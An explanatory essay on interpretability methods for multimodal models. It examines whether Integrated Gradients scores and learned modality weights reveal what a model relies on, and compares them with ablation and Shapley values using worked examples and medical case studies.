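# Whether Integrated Gradients Shows What a Multimodal Model Relies On, and How to Test It Against Learned Modality Weights

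## Attribution, reliance and learned modality weights

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from several kinds of input, or modalities, such as text, images, audio or tables of measurements. These models suit medicine because a patient's record already holds written notes, scans and laboratory values, but researchers also build them to judge sentiment in video and to answer questions about pictures. Most are neural networks, and nobody can tell from their parameters why a patient received a particular risk score. Attribution methods are one way to address this problem, by scoring how much each input feature contributed to a particular output. Integrated Gradients (IG), for instance, adds up the output's gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) along a straight path from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the real one. Some multimodal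 models also contain learned modality weights, which are trained numbers attached to whole modalities and seem to show how much each modality counts.

Suppose a hospital model predicts from notes, chest X-rays and vital signs whether a patient will survive the stay. IG assigns the largest share of its scores to the notes, and the learned weight for the notes is also the largest. The model may well have relied mainly on the notes, but this agreement does not confirm it, because neither number comes from removing the notes and measuring how the prediction changes. *PiCME* (Golovanevsky, Mahableshwarkar et al., 2025) compared IG scores with learned weights in this way for five modalities from a large hospital database.

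### How a multimodal network combines its inputs

Multimodal networks commonly have an encoder for each modality. An encoder is a sub-network that turns the raw input into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. Golovanevsky and colleagues use a language model for discharge summaries and radiology reports, an image network for X-rays, a recurrent network for the time series of vital signs and laboratory results, and a small feed-forward network for demographics. A fusion step combines the embeddings, and a classifier makes a prediction from the result.

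The simplest fusion is concatenation, which lays the embeddings end to end, so that five embeddings of 100 numbers make one vector of 500. Gating puts a learned multiplier in front of each embedding. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, built a chest X-ray network of this type for two images and a short text. When all three inputs are present, its classifier receives

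$$z = [\,g_p q_p\,;\; g_s q_s\,;\; g_t q_t\,;\; a\,]$$

where the q's are the processed embeddings of the primary image, the secondary image and the text, and *a* records which inputs are available. The g's are numbers between 0 and 1 that a small gate network computes afresh for every patient, from all three embeddings together. Cross-attention mixes the modalities more thoroughly: each element of one modality, such as a word, takes up a weighted blend of elements of another, such as patches of an image. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Pathomic Fusion*, go further still with tumour images and genomic data. They multiply every feature of one gated embedding by every feature of the other, which gives the classifier products that belong to both modalities at once.

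Attributions and learned weights apply to different parts of this structure. An analyst can compute attributions for the raw pixels and words, or for the embeddings, as Golovanevsky and colleagues did. Scores on embeddings describe how the classifier uses each embedding, but not which pixels or words shaped it. A gate sits between the encoder and the classifier, and attention weights sit inside the fusion step. Other weights only scale a term of the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and may not be part of the network that makes the prediction.

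### Reliance as the result of an intervention

To find out whether a model relies on a modality, one changes that modality and watches the output. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, writes this for a single input x as

$$\Delta f_m = |f(x) - f(x_{-m})|$$

where f is the model and x₋ₘ is the same input with modality m replaced by a neutral reference, such as a blank image or an empty text. If the predicted risk of death falls from 0.80 to 0.30 without the notes and from 0.80 to 0.78 without the X-ray, the model's reliance on the notes for this patient is 0.50 and its reliance on the X-ray 0.02.

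Across a dataset, reliance is usually measured by the loss of accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, scramble an input by giving each case another case's value, then divide the model's expected error after scrambling by its expected error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means the error doubles. The input can be a group of variables, so the definition also applies to modalities. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, do much the same with accuracy, replacing a case's image or text with that of a randomly chosen test case.

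A model's reliance on a modality can differ between the whole dataset and a single patient. A model that depends on the notes for half of its patients and on the X-ray for the other half relies on both equally on average, but not for any one patient. In *What are you looking at?*, Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025) cover up parts of each modality in turn and record how much the output changes. For one network that reads chest X-rays and clinical reports, the image accounts for 13% of the change over the whole test set but 24% for one patient shown in detail. *PiCME*-style weights that are fixed for all patients cannot capture this variation.

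A model's output can also depend on a modality when its accuracy does not, because the modality may change predictions without making them more correct. Fisher and colleagues also allow for ratios below 1, which can happen when a model has learned a relationship the wrong way round and so makes fewer errors once the misleading input is scrambled.

### Four quantities that need not agree

Much confusion about modality importance comes from treating four things as one.

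| Quantity | What it is a property of | How an analyst obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the label | The dataset | Train models with and without the modality and compare them |
| Reliance | One trained model, on given data | Remove or alter the modality in the input and measure the change |
| Attribution | One trained model together with a method and its settings | Run the method and combine the feature scores |
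| Learned modality weight | One training run | Read the number from the model, its gate or its training loss |

A model can ignore an informative modality. Gapp and colleagues predicted the time to relapse for patients with head and neck tumours from scans and a table of clinical facts. They scored models by the c-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, scored 0.678 from the images alone, and a small network scored 0.572 from the table alone, so the images held more usable information. When the researchers joined the same two types of network into one model, it scored only 0.605. Covering parts of the image did not measurably change this model's output, and the researchers attributed 0% of the output change to the image and 100% to the table. With a different image encoder,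 the combined model scored 0.705, and 65% of the output change came from the image. The test set had just 89 patients, and the result depends somewhat on how large a piece of the image is covered. However, the score of 0.605 is consistent with the first combined model ignoring the images, since a model that used them should have come closer to 0.678.

So the data do not determine which inputs a model relies on. Fisher and colleagues make the general point that several models may predict almost equally well while depending on quite different inputs.

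A feature can receive attribution even when the model doesn't rely on it, as *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. One version of their attribution method fills in unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones. It gave body mass index some of the credit, because body mass index correlates with features the model uses. Another version breaks the correlations before it evaluates the model, and it gave body mass index a score of zero. The first version is "true to the data" and is useful for tasks such as finding genes worth testing in the laboratory. Only the second is "true to the model", which is what a question about reliance requires. However, it feeds the model combinations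 of features that could never occur. This is a serious problem with multimodal records, because an X-ray and its report describe the same lungs.

A learned modality weight is an even less direct measure of reliance than an attribution. Its effect depends on the size of the numbers it multiplies and on what later layers do with the result, so a gate of 0.2 on a large embedding may let through more than a gate of 0.8 on a small one.

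### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model does, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge trusts the reasons given for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Good results with users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

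Agarwal gives a hypothetical multimodal example in which a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and a clinical note. The image attribution marks hazy regions of the lung, and the text attribution marks the word "cough". Any clinician would accept both, but each map would look the same whether the model combined the two findings or relied on the word alone. The example shows why the total attribution for each modality matters as well as the pattern within it.

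Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies. There is no settled way to measure it. Researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions. Removing a modality is one of these proxies, though a fairly direct one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still lists validating faithfulness as an open problem.

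### Who uses the scores, and what shortcuts do to them

Medical researchers use modality scores to decide which data to collect, to look for biological markers and to persuade clinicians that a model is sound. *Pathomic Fusion* uses gradient-based attributions to find the tissue and gene features behind a cancer prognosis. *Feature importance to explain multimodal prediction models* (2024) first divides a patient's predicted outcome among modalities, such as pre-operative records and medication during surgery, and then among individual features.

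The danger in all these uses is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the available data for the wrong reason. *UniMod* (2026) describes a glaucoma model that could pick up the phrase "suspected glaucoma" in the notes and learn almost nothing from the photograph of the eye. Shahid and Iqbal measured how strong a textual shortcut can be, using labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. A model with access to the text of those reports reached an AUROC of 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.643 for a model with one X-ray image. Deleting the names of the diagnoses and their synonyms from the text lowered the AUROC only slightly, to no less than 0.973. A hospital that wants a prediction before the radiologist has written anything could not use such a model, and a sensible-looking heat map over the lungs would not reveal the problem.

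General-purpose models behave similarly. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on medical questions with images. Accuracy was 62.63% with the full input and 53.96% with the text alone. The researchers note that the models may still use an image when they have one, because image and text may support the same answer. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 questions that clinicians had agreed required the image. Without the images, most of the models, including GPT-5, still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o fell to 3.4%, mostly because it refused to answer, so a drop in accuracy after an input is removed does not always mean that the model had been using the missing information.

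### Leave-one-out ablation and the modality Shapley value

Modality ablation removes or replaces a modality and measures the change. The leave-one-out form removes one modality at a time from the full set, so it can understate the importance of modalities that carry overlapping information. For example, a hypothetical model might have an accuracy of 90% from notes and X-ray together, 85% from the notes alone, 80% from the X-ray alone and 50% from neither. Removing the notes lowers accuracy by 10 points and removing the X-ray lowers it by 5, because each can largely replace the other. These small drops suggest that neither matters much, although together they raise accuracy by 40 points.

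The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by adding a modality to every possible subset of the others and averaging the gains. For n modalities, with V(S) as the model's performance when only the subset S is present, modality i receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the full set of modalities. The fractions make the result an average over all orders in which the modalities could arrive. With two modalities there are only two orders. The notes get ½[(85 − 50) + (90 − 80)] = 22.5 points and the X-ray ½[(80 − 50) + (90 − 85)] = 17.5, and the two values add up to the full 40.

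Suppose instead that the model still scores 90% with both modalities but only 50% with either one alone. Leave-one-out assigns 40 points to each modality, 80 in all, while the Shapley value assigns 20 to each. The whole gain is an interaction, which *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) defines as a part of the output that no sum of separate functions of each modality can reproduce. Splitting the gain evenly is a reasonable convention, but the resulting values don't show that each modality was useless by itself.

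Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, found that some trained networks relied mostly on one modality and others combined them. On tweets with pictures, a network that merged the inputs early judged sentiment with 95.01% accuracy. The text's Shapley value was 64.40% of that accuracy and the picture's was 0.52%; a constant guess would achieve the rest. Another task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers treated each sentence as a modality. The values were 21.34% for the premise and 38.25% for the hypothesis. A model given only the premise scored 33.84%, about chance among three answers, so nearly all of the premise's value came from its combination with the hypothesis.

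What the Shapley value measures depends on V. Hu and colleagues keep the trained network fixed and blank out its inputs, which measures the network's reliance on each modality. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) do the same in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* and use the result as the reference for judging heat maps. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) instead defines a separate predictor for each subset of modalities, trained on that subset, so the same formula comes closer to measuring the information in the data. Using a fixed network also requires choosing what to put in place of an absent modality. Hu and colleagues fill a single missing modality with zeros, but when both are missing they replace the network's output with the most common class, because the output for an all-zero input varies with arbitrary details of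 training, such as the random starting values.

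## What Integrated Gradients guarantees and what it leaves open

Ablation and the Shapley value both require running the model repeatedly with inputs missing, which becomes slow when an analyst wants a score for every word and every pixel. Gradients take much less computation, because a single backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the output with respect to every feature, whether it is a pixel, a number in a word's embedding or a potassium level. But a gradient only describes how the output responds to a very small change in a feature, which can differ greatly from how much the feature contributed. Integrated Gradients is an attempt to measure that contribution using gradients.

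### Saturated gradients

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. Input×Gradient carries this idea over to neural networks by multiplying each feature by the gradient at the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how gradients can fail with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

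ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so f climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient and Input×Gradient both give x no credit, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0. A hospital model can saturate in the same way. Once the notes have raised the predicted risk close to its maximum, one more alarming word hardly changes it, and every alarming word may have a gradient near zero.

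Plain gradients also depend on units, which is a second drawback when modalities differ. A change in risk per millimole of potassium is not comparable to a change in risk per step of pixel brightness. Input×Gradient removes the effect of stretching a scale but not of shifting its zero point, so the same temperature can receive different scores in Celsius and Fahrenheit. IG measures each feature from a baseline and avoids both problems, provided that the analyst converts the baseline too. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as affine scale invariance.

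### The formula and its computation

For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient of feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

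In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum. The analyst chooses an output, such as the predicted probability of death, and a baseline value for every input. The program then creates m evenly spaced inputs along the line from the baseline to the actual input and computes the gradient at each one. For each feature, it averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. Finally, the analyst checks that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). If they don't, the sum needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of this difference, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system.

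In a multimodal model, Integrated Gradients changes all the modalities together along the path from baseline to input. Halfway along, the X-ray has half its brightness, every word embedding has half its length, and the potassium level is midway between its baseline and the patient's true value.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that experiments cannot easily settle whether an attribution method works, because a strange result could come from the model, the altered data or the method itself. They instead propose axioms, which are properties that any good method should have.

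The axiom most relevant to modality shares is completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

If a patient's predicted risk is 0.80 and the baseline's is 0.10, the scores add up to 0.70. They are therefore in units of predicted risk and can be expressed as shares of that total. But completeness only fixes the total. A method that gave the entire 0.70 to the first word of the notes would also be complete. Completeness also doesn't imply that deleting the notes would lower the risk by their combined score.

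Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input receive the same attributions, even if their internals differ. IG meets this requirement, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass scores backwards from layer to layer, do not. Learned modality weights don't meet it either. An engineer could halve a gate's value and double the weights in the next layer without changing any prediction or IG score. However, the guarantee applies only when two networks also agree on inputs that never occur. Two models can agree on all real patients and still get different IG scores, because IG also uses their gradients at unrealistic points on the path.

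Two further axioms concern zero scores. Under sensitivity(a), if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Under sensitivity(b), which other papers call "dummy", a feature that the function does not depend on must get zero. The converse of sensitivity(b) does not hold, so a feature with a score of zero can still matter. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example that shows this, though they use it to make a different point. In it, F = min(a, b), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Because a is the smaller of the two along the whole path, a gets a score of 1 and b gets 0, yet setting b to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

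Linearity requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks equal the same weighted sum of the networks' attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a result from the economics of cost sharing that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route from the baseline to the input, satisfy all four of implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. They argue that the straight line is the only single path that treats interchangeable features equally. They acknowledge that methods that average over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all these axioms. Unlike Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value would split the output of min(a, b) evenly, and they call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

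### Inputs that multiply and inputs that duplicate each other

Suppose a model multiplies a text signal a by an image signal b, so F = a·b. The input is (2, 3), the output is 6 and the baseline is (0, 0). The path runs through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient for a is b, or 3α, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 3. The gradient for b is a, or 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 also gives 3. IG therefore splits the output evenly, and the scores add up to 6, as completeness requires. But removing either input reduces the output from 6 to 0. With 20 steps instead of the exact integral, each score would be 3.15 and the total 6.3, a 5% error that the completeness check would detect.

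With a baseline of (1, 0) instead, the path runs through (1 + α, 3α). The gradient for a still averages 1.5, but a now changes by only 1, so its score is 1.5. The gradient for b averages 1.5 and b changes by 3, so its score is 4.5. The text's share falls from 50% to 25%, although the model, input and output are the same and completeness holds in both cases.

In the opposite situation, the two modalities carry the same evidence and either one is enough. The function F = a + b − ab behaves like a logical "or", since it is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 if either input is 1. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the gradient for a is 1 − b, which equals 1 − α along the path and averages 0.5. By symmetry, each input gets a score of 0.5. Removing either the text or the image alone leaves the output at 1, because the other is still present.

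| Function, input and baseline | IG for a and b | Input×Gradient for a and b | Output lost when a alone, or b alone, returns to its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·b at (2, 3), baseline (0, 0) | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| a·b at (2, 3), baseline (1, 0) | 1.5 and 4.5 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 6 |
| a + b − ab at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| min(a, b) at (1, 3), baseline (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
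| a + b − 2ab at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |

The last function is an "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. At (1, 1) its output is 0, the same as at the baseline, and both inputs have IG scores of zero, even though removing either one changes the output to 1. The scores are zero because the gradients are positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second, so they cancel.

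Input×Gradient matches the effect of removal in three of the five rows, where the function is linear in each input separately and the baseline is zero. Deep networks are rarely linear in this way, and the saturated example shows how the match can then fail. For the products and the two logical functions, the IG scores equal the Shapley values because the straight path divides a two-way interaction equally. A 50–50 split in IG scores may therefore mean that both modalities are needed, that either one can be removed without loss, or that each contributes half independently.

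*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) criticises IG for missing redundant and joint effects of this kind. It proposes separating the information each modality holds alone from the information both share and the information that appears only in combination. However, its final contribution score compares only the parts each modality holds alone. In a pure "exclusive or", both parts are zero, so the score would be zero divided by zero. No method can represent an interaction with a single percentage per modality.

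### Baselines for unlike modalities

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a model output near zero. They use a black image for pictures and all-zero embeddings for text. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, although all-zero embeddings do not correspond to any real sentence. Laboratory values have no obvious equivalent, because a potassium level of zero is incompatible with life and a level equal to the hospital average is itself an informative sign of health.

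Medical papers use different baselines. *MvBody* (2025), a model that predicts caesarean sections from body scans and medical data, uses black images and zero vectors. *AMF-MedIT* (2025), a framework for images and tables, uses the average of the training data to analyse its table encoders. For tables, the zero vector and the training average are the same only if each column has been rescaled to average zero.

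The choice of baseline directly affects the scores because IG multiplies each feature's average gradient by its distance from the baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline always scores zero. With an average baseline, an average potassium value gets no credit, even if that normal value is why the model predicts survival. With a black baseline, dark areas of an image get little credit, including the air-filled gap that marks a collapsed lung on an X-ray. If the text baseline is empty and the laboratory baseline is an average patient, the laboratory values can receive a small share simply because most patients are close to average.

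Moving to embeddings, as Golovanevsky and colleagues did, makes the inputs look alike but does not solve the problem. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which presents a method for tissue slides, warns that a zero vector may carry an unintended meaning in embedding space and that a dataset average tends to favour the most common class. It instead takes the baseline for a tumour slide from slides without tumours. This is sensible, but it changes the question to why the model predicted a tumour rather than healthy tissue.

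In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) offer a systematic way to choose baselines. They study models that read scanned documents from the text, the position of the words and the page image. They list candidate baselines for each modality and test every combination by replacing 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features at random and measuring how much the model's performance drops. For each modality, they keep the candidate with the smallest average drop. They reason that every candidate removes information, so a larger drop probably comes from inputs that look unnatural to the model. For one widely used model, this led to an average image, a zero embedding for position and a special mask token for text. The weakness of this procedure is that a candidate can also cause a small drop by leaving some of the information in place.

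Evidence on how much baselines matter in practice is mixed. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored attributions on 500 photographs by inserting and deleting the pixels they ranked highest. IG scored 0.156 with a black image as the baseline, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph, so changing the baseline alone nearly doubled the score. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found only a weak effect for a text model and chose the zero baseline. Such comparisons also depend on what the test puts in place of deleted features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that this replacement changes which attribution method scores best, even for linear models. For those models, IG, Input×Gradient and occlusion are all optimal if the replacement is zero. None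 of these experiments compared modality shares, which have the additional problem that the analyst must choose several baselines at once.

### A path through unrealistic inputs

Even when the baseline and the input are both sensible, most points on the path between them are unlike anything in the training data. For example, a radiology dataset would not pair an X-ray at a tenth of its normal brightness with word embeddings at a tenth of their normal length. Integrated Gradients still counts the model's gradients at these points towards the scores, although training did little to shape them.

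*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) examines this problem in language models by testing which words in a passage led a model to predict the next word. A simple gradient measure identified the decisive word, "Columbia", but IG gave most of the credit to the opening words. Plots of the gradients along the path showed that, about 1% of the way from the baseline, they were very large and concentrated on the first few positions. Language models tend to direct attention to early positions regardless of their content, and near the zero baseline this tendency dominated the gradients.

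They also measured how much the probability of the correct word fell after they replaced the top-ranked words with padding. On a set of narrative passages with LLaMA-3.2 3B, IG scored 0.77, Input×Gradient 1.32 and a random ranking 0.34, where higher is better. For models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the two gradient methods scored almost the same. In one comparison that replaced words with zeros, IG clearly outperformed the researchers' own methods. The distortion is therefore serious for some models and not for others, and an analyst cannot tell which without looking at the gradients along the path.

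The scores also depend on the choice of path. Suppose that for F = a·b the path brings in the text first, while the image is still at zero, and then the image. The output doesn't change when the text comes in and rises by 6 when the image does, so the text scores 0 and the image scores 6. Reversing the order gives the text 6 and the image 0. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness. The straight line gives each input 3 because it moves them at the same pace, but nothing about the model makes that pace the correct one.

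*FRInGe* (2026) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) review many alternatives to standard IG. Expected Gradients averages IG over baselines drawn from real data, Guided IG follows a path through points with small gradients, and Blur-IG gradually sharpens a blurred image. Other methods use a generative model to keep the path closer to realistic inputs. These methods can reduce noise, but they also change what the scores add up to or how they divide the total. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), for example, averages over baselines placed along the original path, so its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction along that path, rather than the change from the original baseline. A modality share from one of these methods is therefore not directly comparable with a share from standard IG.

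### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem in the examples above is general for a large family of methods. They imagine a user who wants to know how a model's output behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value, such as whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. The user must decide between two hypotheses about this behavior from the attribution scores alone.

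The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the small interval around the feature's value, which is normally true of a black image or an all-zero vector. The class of possible models must include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this condition.

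Under these conditions, any decision rule that uses only the attributions satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin would give 0.5 for both, so the attributions are not guaranteed to improve on guessing.

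The proof shows that a model's local behaviour and its attributions can vary independently. For a single feature with value 1 and baseline 0, completeness fixes the score at F(1) − F(0). A model can be rising, falling or flat near 1 and still have the same difference, because changes elsewhere between 0 and 1 can offset its behaviour there. A positive score therefore does not guarantee that increasing the feature raises the output, or a zero score that the output is insensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so it also covers whole modalities.

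The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. For very simple models of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, they prove that under certain conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every test, both for predicting the direction of the change in the model's output and for finding the features with the largest effects. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. Every method was near chance on images, but those tests changed individual pixels in small networks, so they are weak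 evidence about an entire modality.

The theorem still allows several ways to learn about a model's behaviour. Most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the plain gradient reliably detects a response to sufficiently small changes. A user can also run any model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model with ten features whose output cannot change too steeply. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

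The theorem also does not cover the effect of replacing a modality with its baseline, because it concerns an interval that excludes at least part of the baseline. IG is better suited to measuring this effect, since it is built from the difference between the input and the baseline. If only one modality departs from its baseline, completeness makes its score equal to the effect of removing it. If two or more do, the product and the "or" function show that a modality's score can differ from the effect of removing it.

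### Logits, probabilities and the softmax argument

An analyst also has to decide which output to explain. A classifier usually computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

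IG on a logit can therefore give a large share to a modality that has no effect on the model's predictions. Suppose a two-class model has logits t and 0, where t comes from the text, so the image has no influence. Adding 10v to both logits, where v comes from the image, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. But with t = 1, v = 1 and a zero baseline, IG on the first logit gives the text 1 and the image 10, so the image's share is 91% even though the probabilities do not depend on it. Implementation invariance does not rule this out, since the two models' logits are different functions even though their probabilities are identical.

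*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect with Grad-CAM, another gradient-based method, on a standard image network. After the alteration, the heat map for the logit highlighted the upper left corner of every picture, while the heat map for the probability did not change.

Nobody is likely to add such a function on purpose, but Srinivas and Fleuret argue that ordinary gradients look sensible because the logits also contain an implicit model of what typical inputs of each class look like. When they trained networks to make this implicit model more accurate, the gradient maps became clearer, and when they made it less accurate, the maps got worse. A convincing heat map may therefore partly reflect what the class looks like rather than what decided the prediction, which is another reason to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness.

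An analyst can avoid this problem by attributing either a probability or the difference between two logits, because the added function does not change the probabilities and cancels in the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues define IG for an output between 0 and 1 and apply it to the probability of the top class, but later researchers often use logits. The problem does not arise in models with a single sigmoid output, which include many mortality models, because adding a function to the one logit would change the probability.

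### A narrower question than ablation

Defenders of IG can reply that much of this criticism faults it for not doing something it was not designed to do. IG divides the difference between two outputs among the features, but does not predict what would happen if someone changed one of them. Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), explicitly distinguishes attribution, which splits up a single prediction, from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction would change under an intervention. It describes confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise state that their method does not address interactions between features. On this view, even the dependence on a baseline can be an advantage, because an explicit baseline makes clear what question is being asked, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*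 (2026) notes.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that removing pixels may make a picture look unnatural, so that the output falls only because the network has never encountered anything like it. This is a fair objection to ablation, but it also applies to IG, since most inputs along its path are unnatural.

In practice, IG is useful but not the best available method. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight document datasets. IG was among the best at satisfying completeness, as expected from its construction, and ranked among the top four on faithfulness. Occlusion, which covers parts of the input and measures how the output changes, came first. Most of the faithfulness tests also replace parts of the input, which probably favours occlusion, but reliance here means that such replacements change the output.

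The reply defends the method successfully, but it does not make a modality's share of the attribution evidence that the model relies on that modality. The practical case for IG is also weaker for modalities than for pixels. Thousands of pixels have far too many subsets to test, but five modalities have only 32, so an analyst can test them all for each patient after choosing what to substitute for the missing modalities.

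## From feature scores to one share per modality

IG gives a score to every word, pixel and laboratory value, whereas a learned weight is one number for a whole modality. To compare them, an analyst must pool thousands of feature scores into one number per modality. The analyst then usually divides each number by the total to get modality shares. IG's axioms do not specify how to do this, and common rules can rank the same modalities differently.

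### Five pooling rules

Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.70 higher than the baseline's, and IG divides this difference among 106 features. Four words in the notes score 0.30, 0.10, −0.20 and −0.10. Of the X-ray's 100 patches, 70 score 0.01 and 30 score −0.01. Two laboratory values score 0.15 and 0.05. The table gives the pooled numbers, with rounded shares in brackets.

| Pooling rule | Notes (4 features) | X-ray (100 features) | Laboratory values (2 features) |
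|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.10 (14%) | 0.40 (57%) | 0.20 (29%) |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.70 (37%) | 1.00 (53%) | 0.20 (11%) |
| Sum of positive scores only | 0.40 (31%) | 0.70 (54%) | 0.20 (15%) |
| Mean absolute value per feature | 0.175 (61%) | 0.010 (4%) | 0.100 (35%) |
| L2 norm (square root of the sum of squares) | 0.387 (60%) | 0.100 (15%) | 0.158 (24%) |

The X-ray has many features with small scores, so it ranks first under the first three rules and last under the other two. The notes rank above the laboratory values under every rule except the signed sum, where their positive and negative scores largely cancel.

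Only the signed sum preserves completeness, so its results add up to 0.70. It measures a modality's net contribution, which can be small even when individual words matter a great deal. Its shares are also hard to interpret when the modalities' contributions have opposite signs. For example, contributions of 0.90 and −0.20 give shares of 129% and −29%.

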